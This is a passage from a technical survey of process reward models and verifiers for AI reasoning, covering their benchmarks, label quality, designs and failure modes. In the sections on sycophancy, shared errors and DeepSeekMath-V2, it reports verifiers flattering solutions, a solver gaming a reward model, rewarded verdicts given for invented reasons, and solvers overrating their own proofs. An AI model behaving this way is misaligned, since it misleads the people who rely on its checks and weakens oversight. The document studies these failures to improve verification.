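Annotators with at least a university degree saw the image, the question and the correct answer, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A step was neutral if it contained no reasoning or added no information, which is a narrower definition than PRM800K's. A verifier must find every wrong step, because newer solvers often correct their own mistakes, and a label for only the first error would leave out the steps after the correction.

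The usual measure is macro F1, on which guessing at random on every step would score at most about 50. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that a trained 3-billion-parameter verifier did about as well as GPT-4o, although the only mathematics in its training data was elementary. In October 2026, Qiao and colleagues reported 62.2 for a trained verifier. Kuang and colleagues also tested their tool-using verifier, TIM-PRM, on this benchmark.

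### Benchmarks in which a step is an action

An agent's step can be wrong even if nothing in its text is false, for example when the agent calls the wrong tool or deletes a file the user needs. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a verifier can pick the correct next action over a plausible wrong one. Each of the 984 items contains both actions, the user's request, the agent's actions so far and a description of the tools. Guessing would be right half the time.

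The items come from four existing benchmarks for tool use, and the team obtained the wrong actions in two ways. In *offline sampling*, a model received the history of a correct run and proposed the next action. If the proposal differed in substance from the correct action, it became the wrong option. This method isolates single mistakes but doesn't capture how one mistake leads to another, so in *online sampling* the model carried out the whole task. A language model then located the first wrong action in each failed run and wrote a replacement.

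A run can often continue correctly in more than one way, so some of the "wrong" actions were acceptable. To remove them, the team used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the action labelled correct was strictly better. The team kept an item if all three models judged it better, dropped the item if none did, and had people check some of the rest. In a sample of 100 items, the models' decisions matched human judgement 96% of the time.

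Many open models and PRMs trained for mathematics or web browsing scored no higher than 55%, barely better than guessing. Commercial models did much better, as did a 4-billion-parameter verifier that Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train on tool use. Two versions trained to imitate example verdicts lost 20.4% and 13.6% of their performance on kinds of task not in their training data.

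*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels complete runs instead of pairs. Five models attempted 200 tasks, from answering questions with web search to customer service, producing 1,000 runs with 8,509 labelled steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. A visit to a valid web address that returns an error gets 0, because an agent sometimes has to try things out. After a mistake, every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task.

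Two annotators labelled each run, agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. They could consult labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of the steps. Judging from the benchmark's published statistics, a verifier that labelled every step +1 (correct) would match roughly 60%, so these models were not far ahead of it. In successful runs on BFCL, one of the task sets, 91.8% of the steps are correct, so the same verifier would score 91.8%.

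Fan and colleagues tested 20 models and found that they gave positive labels too readily and had trouble telling neutral steps from wrong ones. The team also warns against comparing agents by their share of correct steps. The weakest agent, Qwen3-4B, had a fairly high share because it gave up early on hard tasks, before it could make many mistakes that depended on earlier ones. The team therefore measures whether a verifier finds the first error as well.

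TRAIL contains 148 traces, or records of agent runs, in which annotators marked 841 errors. That is an average of almost six per run, so a verifier that found only the first error in each run would miss more than four-fifths of the errors.

Agent runs also remain hard for verifiers. Agent Error Bench tests whether they can find the earliest faulty step in household, shopping and research tasks. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter verifier, which had no training on agents, found that step in 54.0% of runs. GPT-4.1, an older model, found it in 28.0% with a simple prompt and 45.0% with a specialised debugging method.

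### Which benchmarks still separate models?

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran current models on several of these benchmarks with the same prompt layout. They also trained small verifiers, one on PRM800K and one on proofs whose steps they had labelled with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. IMO-GradingBench, in the last column, consists of proofs of 30 olympiad problems, and human graders scored each proof as a whole.

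| Verifier, October 2026 | ProcessBench, F1 | PRMBench, first-error accuracy | Hard2Verify, whole solutions | IMO-GradingBench, whole proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| 4B verifier trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 43.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
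| 4B verifier trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | 47.4 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 79.5 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 58.4 |

The last two columns show balanced accuracy.

ProcessBench no longer distinguishes between strong verifiers. The small verifier trained on PRM800K scores within two points of the Claude models on it, but falls far behind them on harder proofs. All the scores are below the 87.9 that o1-mini got in 2024 with a different prompt, which is stronger evidence that the benchmark is limited than that o1-mini is a better verifier.

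On PRMBench, an untrained model with 8 billion parameters ties with Claude Opus 5, although both name the first error in fewer than half the cases. This may be because PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors. A redundant step can be valid, so a verifier looking for incorrect mathematics may not flag it. These accuracies are not comparable with PRMScores, and the 74.6 from *GPRM* leaves room for improvement on that measure. However, most verifiers in *GPRM*'s comparison score above 97 on recognising different correct solutions to the same problem, so that part of PRMBench has already reached its ceiling.

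Hard2Verify clearly separates the small verifiers from the large ones, but the four commercial models scored within five points of each other on only 200 solutions. A year earlier, GPT-5 had already reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on whole solutions with Pandit and colleagues' prompt. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the wrong steps with both a simple prompt and a more elaborate method, which was clearly better only on longer and harder mathematical papers. First-error identification left more room for improvement, since GPT-5's best result in October 2025 was 75.7, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scored the newer models only on whole solutions.

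Methods still differ on Hard2Verify under a stricter test. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) measures what share of flawed solutions a method rejects if it may reject at most 5% of the good ones. With gpt-oss-120B as the verifier, a single judgement rejected 54.4% of the flawed solutions, a vote over several judgements rejected 69.2%, and the paper's method rejected 84.7%.

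The trained verifiers' results on VisualProcessBench are closer to guessing than to a perfect score, and the agent benchmarks also leave much room.

### How reliable are the labels?

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect verifier will score about 95%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ProcessBench probably contains some wrong labels, especially on olympiad problems. The first three experts all agreed on where the error was in only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that the team kept, whereas they all agreed on 95.9% of the flawless GSM8K solutions. The disputed solutions that the team dropped probably contained even subtler errors.

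Some disagreements between a verifier and a benchmark come from different rules about what counts as an error, rather than from mistakes. In ProcessBench, a missing justification is an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' Lean labels also mark true steps as errors when they lack a justification. They think this explains most of their verifier's low score on ProcessBench. During a longer training run, the number of solutions in which the verifier flagged a step before the first error marked by experts rose from 158 to 379. The training data also changed during that run, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

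The same team built a benchmark of 200 proofs from its own labels, and all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26. One of those proofs stops before reaching its conclusion. Under the team's rule its last step is incorrect, but the four models accepted all 19 steps, each of which may well be true on its own. Some of the labels may also be wrong. Claude Opus 5 checked 30 flagged steps from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error in the team's larger collection, without seeing the labels, and judged 13 of the 30 sound in each class. A verifier trained on labels of this kind can do well on the benchmark partly by learning their quirks.

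Using language models as annotators introduces another bias. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 helped decide which items to keep in ToolPRMBench and were then evaluated on it. Items on which they would have preferred the "wrong" action were less likely to be kept, which favours them over other models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns of a similar circularity when the same family of models supplies both the training reward and the final evaluation. The human labels in AgentProcessBench avoid most of this problem. Seeing a model's suggestions may still influence annotators, but these annotators often disagreed with all three models, which suggests that they did not simply copy the suggestions.

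A verifier's score also depends on which model wrote the solutions. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check one another's solutions, and all three caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, most easily. ProcessBench's solutions come from models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, so a good score there is weak evidence that a verifier can catch the mistakes of a current frontier model. Hard2Verify will become outdated in the same way, since its solvers date from 2025.

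### Does a high score predict better choices?

Alibaba's comparison of label sources already suggested that finding errors and choosing answers are different skills, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found a similar mismatch with proofs. Their verifier trained on PRM800K scored eight points higher on ProcessBench than the one trained on Lean labels. But when each had to pick one of 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, the PRM800K verifier picked a correct proof 33.2% of the time and the Lean verifier 35.9%, compared with 32.4% for random choice. These differences are small and based on 30 problems, but the Lean verifier also did better on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, which are closer to the task of choosing proofs.

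*MedPRMBench* (2026) reports that a verifier for medical reasoning reached a PRMScore of 86.5 and raised a false alarm on only 2.1% of flawless solutions. Using this verifier to select among 64 answers to medical questions helped only modestly. By contrast, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between its benchmark scores and results in best-of-N selection. It tests reward models that score whole answers, so its task is already close to selection.

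In best-of-N, a verifier must tell apart solutions to the same problem. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of the olympiad proofs, but graders considered only 30% correct. When it accepts most of the 16 candidates, its choice among them is close to random.

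## How does a verifier judge by reading alone, and where does it fail?

The simplest passive verifier is a *scoring verifier*, which gives each step a number between 0 and 1 as its estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by adding a small output layer. At the end of step *t*, this layer turns the model's internal state into a number *z*ₜ, and a sigmoid function turns that number into a score:

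*r*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*ₜ))

If *z*ₜ is 0, the score is 0.5, and if *z*ₜ is 3, it is about 0.95. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does not use the extra layer. Its verifier predicts "+" or "−" as the next token after a step, and the score is the probability of "+" computed over these two tokens only. The formula is the same, with *z*ₜ as the raw score of "+" minus the raw score of "−".

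Training reduces a penalty called the *cross-entropy loss*. For a step with label *y*ₜ, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is wrong, the loss is:

loss = −[*y*ₜ log *r*ₜ + (1 − *y*ₜ) log(1 − *r*ₜ)]

Only one of the two terms applies to any given step. A wrong step that scores 0.9 gives a loss of about 2.3, while one that scores 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.1. The loss is therefore largest when the verifier is confident and wrong.

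### From step scores to one score

Choosing among solutions requires one number for each. Common rules take the lowest step score, the product of all the scores or the last score. In this invented example, a verifier has scored three four-step solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
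| B | 0.95, 0.60, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.90, 0.30, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.95 |

The minimum selects A, the product selects B and the last score selects C, even though C's second step is probably wrong.

If a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, one correct step wrongly scored low can give a sound solution a low score. The product of the step scores would be the probability that every step is correct if the errors were independent, but it penalises length. A solution with 20 steps scored 0.95 each gets 0.36, while one with four steps scored 0.80 each gets 0.41.

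Using the last score makes sense if it already covers the earlier steps. Zhu and colleagues label a step correct only if all the steps before it are correct too. A verifier that had learned this rule perfectly would never produce the rise from 0.30 to 0.90 in solution C. But ordinary training doesn't enforce the rule because, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* points out, it usually treats each step as a separate classification and ignores how neighbouring steps depend on each other.

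Scoring verifiers take little compute to run because they generate no text. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) describes one with only about 2 million parameters, which ranks solutions by reading the solver's internal states at the step boundaries. It did at least as well as a text-reading verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 tests, but using it requires access to those states.

Scoring verifiers perform worse on unfamiliar problems and solution styles. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by showing the verifier similar problems and steps with their labels, which raised its ProcessBench F1 from 59.9 to 65.8.

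### Writing an analysis before the verdict

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, used the language model's ability to write. They trained models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and took the probability of "Yes" as the score for the whole solution. In a second version, the verifier first works through the solution in writing. It writes *K* separate analyses, 32 by default, and averages the results:

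*r* = (1/*K*) × sum over *k* of *p*("Yes" | problem, solution, analysis *k*)

One of their test problems is to calculate how much a man saves by replacing a $60 cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution leaves out the word "each" and prices the pair at $8 instead of $16, so it gets savings of $42 instead of $34. A scoring verifier gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the price of the pair, detected the difference and gave the solution 0.0015.

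Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training analyses with access to a reference solution. The reference was needed because a random yes-or-no guess is right half the time, so many poor analyses still reach the right verdict. When the trained 9-billion-parameter verifier chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. On the harder MATH problems, a verifier trained only on school mathematics raised the share from 28% to 44.6%. Part of each gain comes from having several solutions to choose from.

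Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, applied the idea to individual steps. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, starts from a model already trained to reason at length. In their initial tests, such models proved unreliable without further training. Changing a few words of the prompt could move the F1 score by 3 to 4 points. Some models solved the problem instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

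To fix this, the team had a 32-billion-parameter model check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 checks, with about 8,000 step labels, in which every verdict matched the human label. A 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM trained on them scored higher on ProcessBench than a scoring verifier built from the same model and trained on 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM also did better outside mathematics. When each verifier helped choose among 32 answers to each graduate-level physics question, ThinkPRM led by 8 percentage points, though that is only about seven more correct answers out of 86.

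*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the verifier's analysis a fixed outline. The verifier reviews the earlier steps, states the purpose of the current step, traces where its numbers come from, and then checks its consistency and calculations. One test problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime that isn't prime when its digits are reversed. The answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13, but the solution being checked identifies 19 as prime, never reverses it, and gives 23 as the answer. Two scoring verifiers rated the step about 23 at 0.99 and 0.86. R-PRM's analysis found that the solution had not properly checked the smaller primes, and it rated the step at 0.05.

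R-PRM scored 65.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a scoring verifier of the same size trained on the same human-labelled dataset. She and colleagues then trained it to prefer analyses that ended in the right verdict, which raised the score to 70.4. This second stage also made the verifier more suspicious:

| Problems | Flawed solutions with the error located, before → after | Sound solutions accepted, before → after |
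|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.2% → 72.0% | 92.7% → 91.7% |
| MATH | 60.3% → 71.2% | 88.2% → 83.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 48.6% → 60.2% | 77.3% → 67.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 40.1% → 55.5% | 75.5% → 65.6% |

On the olympiad problems, the verifier found many more errors but wrongly rejected about a third of the sound solutions.

These comparisons probably overstate the value of writing itself, because larger models wrote the training analyses for both ThinkPRM and R-PRM, and the smaller models may have picked up some of their skill. In the ScalePRM experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the verifier without explanations beat the one with explanations on ProcessBench by 4.1 points when each training example came from a single check, but by only 1.8 points when it came from a vote of 16. This suggests that written analyses help only if the training examples are good.

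### A second model that checks the criticisms

*DeepSeekMath-V2* is the strongest evidence for reading alone, because it deals with full proofs and uses no proof checker. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Mathematicians scored a set of proofs in the same way. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's reward for a score *s*′ on a proof that the experts had scored *s* was:

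reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Under this reward, a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason and still receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which reads the verifier's criticisms and judges whether the problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. Because the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the final rating, some of that rise may reflect the meta-verifier's biases.

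The team observed that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, so they used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the problems it reported. Each proof then received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses. A proof with no confirmed problems got a 1, and unclear cases went to experts or were dropped from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

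The verifier also supplied the reward for training the solver, which had to write a proof and then grade it:

reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-grade) × (quality of self-analysis)

A solver that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect scores 0. If it instead reports the failure and explains it well, it scores 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1.

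For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check independently has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, all 64 will miss it about 0.1% of the time.

Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs that experts judged complete had passed all 64 checks.

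### Finer scores from a general model

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, got better judgements from a general model without training it. Their verifier judges an agent's whole run rather than single steps. A judge that has to name one score from 1 to 5 will often give two runs the same score, even if it was less sure about one of them. Kwok and colleagues instead use the probability of every possible score:

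expected score = sum over all scores *g* of *p*(*g*) × *g*

If the model gives one run a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4, the expected score is 4.7. If it gives another run chances of 55% and 45%, the expected score is 4.55, so the two runs no longer tie.

In one test, the verifier made 100 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect attempt to speed up a database query. The ordinary judge, using a five-point scale, preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, so breaking ties by coin toss would give about 56 right choices. Expected scores on the same scale gave 69 right choices, and expected scores on a 20-point scale gave 77. The 20-point scale also produced 23 wrong choices, whereas the ordinary judge never preferred the incorrect attempt.

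On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the ordinary judge gave tied scores in 26.7% of comparisons, while using the expected score produced no ties. Increasing the number of score levels to 20 raised the verifier's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. In another test, the verifier was asked separately whether the run met the requirements, produced the right output and was free of error messages. Its accuracy was 78.3% with all three questions and at most 76.4% with any one of them.

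Using Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among five attempts by the newer GPT-5.5 raised the share of tasks solved from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have raised it to 92.1%, so reading produced a little over a third of the possible gain.

### Which steps does a scoring verifier misjudge?

Kuang and colleagues looked through a random sample of errors by VisualPRM, a scoring verifier for problems with images, and sorted 57 misjudged steps by cause:

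| Cause | Steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Misread image | 20 | The step misdescribed the image, and the verifier accepted it |
| Undervalued first step | 19 | The step restated the problem, and the verifier scored it low |
| Wrong knowledge | 8 | The step used a wrong fact or formula, and the verifier accepted it |
| Undervalued final step | 6 | The step correctly finished a correct solution, and the verifier scored it low |
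| Other | 4 | |

The undervalued first and final steps make up 25 of the 57 cases. Kuang and colleagues think these errors come from VisualPRM's Monte Carlo labels, which can give a valid step a low score because the problem is hard. In the 28 cases of misread images and wrong knowledge, by contrast, the step got something wrong that the verifier failed to see or know. The sample is small and covers only one verifier, so the proportions may not hold for others.

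### Agreeing with what the solution states

A verifier is *sycophantic* when it accepts a claim because the solution states it, for example that a graph is a parabola. Training can reinforce this because most steps in the data are correct, so a verifier that nearly always agrees is usually right. When Kuang and colleagues gave solutions with errors ten times as much weight in training, the macro F1 of their smaller verifier rose from 56.7 to 60.3, so training can also correct at least part of the problem.

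*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) reports a similar *agreement bias* in models that judge agents from text and images, even though the same models can describe the desired behaviour well. Its remedy is to have the model write down what it expects before it sees the agent's work. Requests can also strongly shape what solvers produce. In *BrokenMath* (2025), a small model tried to prove false statements when asked to. When it was asked to prove the opposite of those statements instead, it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. This rules out a firm belief in the false statements, but a model with no idea which version was true would behave the same way.

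Some verifiers lean towards rejecting answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites results for a trained reward model that rejected 39.2% of right answers and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones. It also cites results for a language model that leaned towards accepting, which accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH problems.

Wording can sway a verifier's verdict, even in an answer that makes no claim. According to the same review, Llama-3-70B accepted wrong answers consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. The review also describes a solver that had learned to earn high scores from a PRM but lost 43% of its gain when its solutions were reworded.

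### Errors that the solver and verifier share

A second opinion is worth less if it comes from a model that makes the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. In its simplest form, the measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions and are both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5 and both are wrong on 5.5%. The full version also accounts for which wrong answers the models prefer and how confident they are.

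Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. The team also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a stronger verifier may not be more independent.

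Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much shared errors reduce the benefit of verification across 37 models. They define *verifier gain* as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solver's own accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted solutions are correct and the gain is 22 points. If the verifier shares the solver's errors and accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 3 points.

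Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking solutions by models of a different family. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from checking themselves because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions but in only 1% to 2% of those from older families. Shao and colleagues found that their solver, before they trained it to grade itself, tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

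A check can also repeat the solver's argument without testing it. Khalifa and colleagues give an example in which ThinkPRM checks a solution to a problem about cutting a small cube from the corner of a block. According to the solution, the cut removes three square faces and exposes three new ones, so the surface area stays the same. ThinkPRM's check includes a doubt about this argument, repeats the argument, briefly turns to another approach and then returns to the first. The verdict is right because the argument is right, but such a check could also pass a plausible but wrong argument. Calculating the new surface area face by face would have been a more independent test.

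### What can more thinking fix?

More thinking helps most when the text already contains everything needed to find the error. The verifier could have caught the overlooked "each" and the skipped prime by reading more carefully. Repeated checks also help with occasional slips. The verifier from She et al. improved from 62.8 to 67.6 on ProcessBench when it wrote four analyses per step instead of two.

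Repeating a check helps only to a point, because repetition doesn't correct an error the verifier makes consistently. In Kwok and colleagues' tests, using 16 evaluations instead of one raised accuracy from 74.7% to about 77.5%, and most of the improvement came early. Longer checks can also reduce performance. On 200 olympiad-level solutions, the untrained reasoning model that Khalifa and colleagues tested got worse once its checks exceeded 16,000 tokens, while ThinkPRM kept improving.

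| Failure | Does more thinking help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked word or skipped case | Often | A fixed list of things to check |
| Occasional slip by the verifier | Yes, especially over repeated checks | A calculator, if the slip is in arithmetic |
| Undervalued first or final step | Sometimes, if the verifier analyses what the step states | Better training labels |
| Agreement with a false premise | Only if the verifier can establish the truth itself | More flawed examples in training, or an independent source |
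| Error shared with the solver | Rarely | A different kind of model, or an outside check |
| Wrong or missing knowledge | Only if the model can recall the right fact | A reference source |
| Misread image | Rarely, if the verifier misreads it in the same way | A better reading of the image |

Lu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since verification helped more in mathematics and logic than in other tasks. A mathematical argument usually contains what a reader needs to test it, but a claim about a date or a drug dose often doesn't. If a step misquotes a contract that the verifier has never seen, it may still be consistent with the rest of the solution, and even 64 readings could all accept it.

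## How does a verifier plan its checks before it judges?

A verifier with tools has to choose what to use them for. Before it starts checking, it writes a *verification plan* that states what to check and how.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, give an example in which a solution needs the number of ways to choose 3 items from 34. The solution puts it at 5,884, but the right number is 5,984. A generative verifier that only read the solution copied the wrong number into its review and accepted the solution. A verifier that could run Python caught the error. Simplified, its check went like this:

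1. Read the step: choosing 3 items from 34 gives 5,884.
2. Plan the check: recalculate the number in Python.
3. Call the tool: run a program that computes 34 × 33 × 32 ÷ 6.
4. Read the reply: 5,984.
5. Analyse it: the number in the solution is 100 too low.
6. Give a verdict: incorrect.

Kuang and colleagues' verifier for problems that include images follows the same order, but its tool call is an open question about the image. AgentV-RL plans all its checks of a solution, then carries them out one at a time.

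### Calling a tool, moving on and stopping

A language model only produces text, so separate software has to run the code it writes. In AgentV-RL, the model puts its code between two markers, and the closing marker ends its turn. The software then runs the code, adds the output to the text so far, and restarts the model from there.

The model can also end a turn by marking a check or the analysis as finished. The team instructs it to finish the analysis once it has completed every planned check or found a clear error, and allows at most three Python calls. If a turn breaks the required format, the software discards it and goes back.

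The model decides that a check needs no tool by finishing the check without writing code. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) give their verifier a clearer rule in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*. The verifier judges simple points of logic and consistency by reading, and sends equations, counting and exact calculations to a set of Python tools. Their system, AGPV, lists the key claims in a solution and checks them in order. If a claim fails, another model call redoes the solution from that point.

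A verifier may make some errors because it chooses not to use a tool. In AgentV-RL's tests, at least half of the verifications with a wrong verdict contained no tool call, while those with a right verdict had a median of one. But solutions that are hard to check with code would produce the same pattern.

When a check fails, either the claim is false or the check itself broke down. About one in ten of AgentV-RL's Python calls ended in an error, which is not evidence for or against the step. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore records four possible outcomes: the condition holds, evidence refutes it, the environment doesn't allow the check, or the check did not finish. In this system, a check that crashes or times out can never help a claim pass.

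AGPV stops at the first claim that fails, because later claims may depend on it. When Zou and colleagues made AGPV continue to the end, it used 47% more tokens, and the share of right answers after correction fell from 77.1% to 74.1%. An auditor who wants a list of every error would still need the longer check.

### Checking from both ends

AgentV-RL checks each solution twice. A *forward agent* starts from the problem and checks whether each step is enough to establish the next. A *backward agent* starts from the answer, works out what must be true for it to be right, and checks that the answer meets the problem's conditions. In the trained system, both agents are the same model with different instructions.

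Each agent works in three stages. In the planning stage, it breaks the solution into smaller checks but may not compute or judge anything yet. In the validation stage, it carries out the checks and can use Python. In the verdict stage, it reviews its findings and writes "true" or "false". The probability of "true" is the score.

Suppose a problem asks for all real numbers *x* such that √(*x* + 6) = *x*, and a solver writes:

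1. Square both sides: *x* + 6 = *x*².
2. Rearrange: *x*² − *x* − 6 = 0.
3. Factor: (*x* − 3)(*x* + 2) = 0.
4. So *x* = 3 or *x* = −2. Answer: 3 and −2.

A verification in the style of AgentV-RL could look like this:

| Stage | Forward agent | Backward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Check the squaring, the rearrangement, the factoring and the values that follow from it | Check that both values satisfy the original equation, and that each operation is reversible |
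| Python call | Expand (*x* − 3)(*x* + 2) | Compute √(*x* + 6) − *x* for *x* = 3 and *x* = −2 |
| Reply | *x*² − *x* − 6 | 0 and 4 |
| Analysis | Each line follows from the one before | −2 is not a solution, because √4 is 2 and not −2 |
| Verdict | True | False |

The steps correctly show that any solution of the original equation must be 3 or −2, but they don't show that both numbers are solutions, because squaring can introduce false ones. A careful forward agent could notice this too, and either agent could do these calculations without Python.

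The system combines the two results differently depending on their use. To choose among solutions, it averages the scores, so a forward score of 0.90 and a backward score of 0.04 would give 0.47. To decide whether a solver should revise its work, it accepts a solution only if both agents accept it, so the solver in this example would have to try again.

The agents check sub-steps, but the system returns only one verdict per solution. Zhang, Fu and colleagues do not report testing whether the system correctly identifies the first error.

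The two directions differ less in the paper's examples than the design suggests. In one example, the solution expands the product of two polynomials incorrectly and then solves for two unknown coefficients. The backward agent plans to check the expansion, then the equations, then the final values, which is the same order the solution follows. It expands the product by hand, calls Python to confirm the result and finds two wrong terms.

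The forward example concerns the ten roots of *x*¹⁰ + (13*x* − 1)¹⁰ = 0. The solution assumes that if *r* is a root, so is 1/(13*r*). The agent checks the solution without using any tools. It substitutes 1/(13*r*) into the equation and finds that the assumption doesn't follow. It still completes its other three checks and finds a second error, a false claim that the roots add up to 0.

### How much does AgentV-RL gain?

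The main version is a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, which the team trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In the main test, an older solver, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and each verifier chose one. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right:

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentV-RL, 4B | 93.3% | 79.0% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
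| Qwen3-4B without this training | 92.2% | 72.4% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| Best process reward model (7B) | 95.4% | 70.2% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Best outcome reward model (70B) | 91.5% | 55.4% | 44.4% | 40.0% |

Zhang, Fu and colleagues highlight AgentV-RL's 25.2-point lead on MATH500 over an outcome reward model that scored 53.8%, which was not the best outcome reward model tested. AgentV-RL leads the best process reward model by 8.8 points on MATH500 and by two of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, but scores lower than it on GSM8K. They report no result for a plain majority vote, which beat all four verifiers in Alibaba's comparison of label sources.

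Other tests measured the accuracy of verdicts outside mathematics. Using Python, AgentV-RL correctly judged 70.9% of solutions to programming problems, compared with 57.1% for Qwen3-4B. Using web search, it correctly judged 66.0% of answers to questions that require several sources, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-4B.

Tools explain only part of the improvement in mathematics:

| Verifier, best of 128 | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
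|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| AgentV-RL without tools | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| AgentV-RL with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

On MATH500, 5.0 points of the 6.6-point gain came without tools. That part could come from the plan, the second direction, the training or longer reasoning. AgentV-RL writes about 8,300 tokens per verification, compared with about 2,600 for Qwen3-4B. Without training, the same procedure beat Qwen3-4B by at most 2.6 points on Gaokao2023, so training probably accounts for much of the gain.

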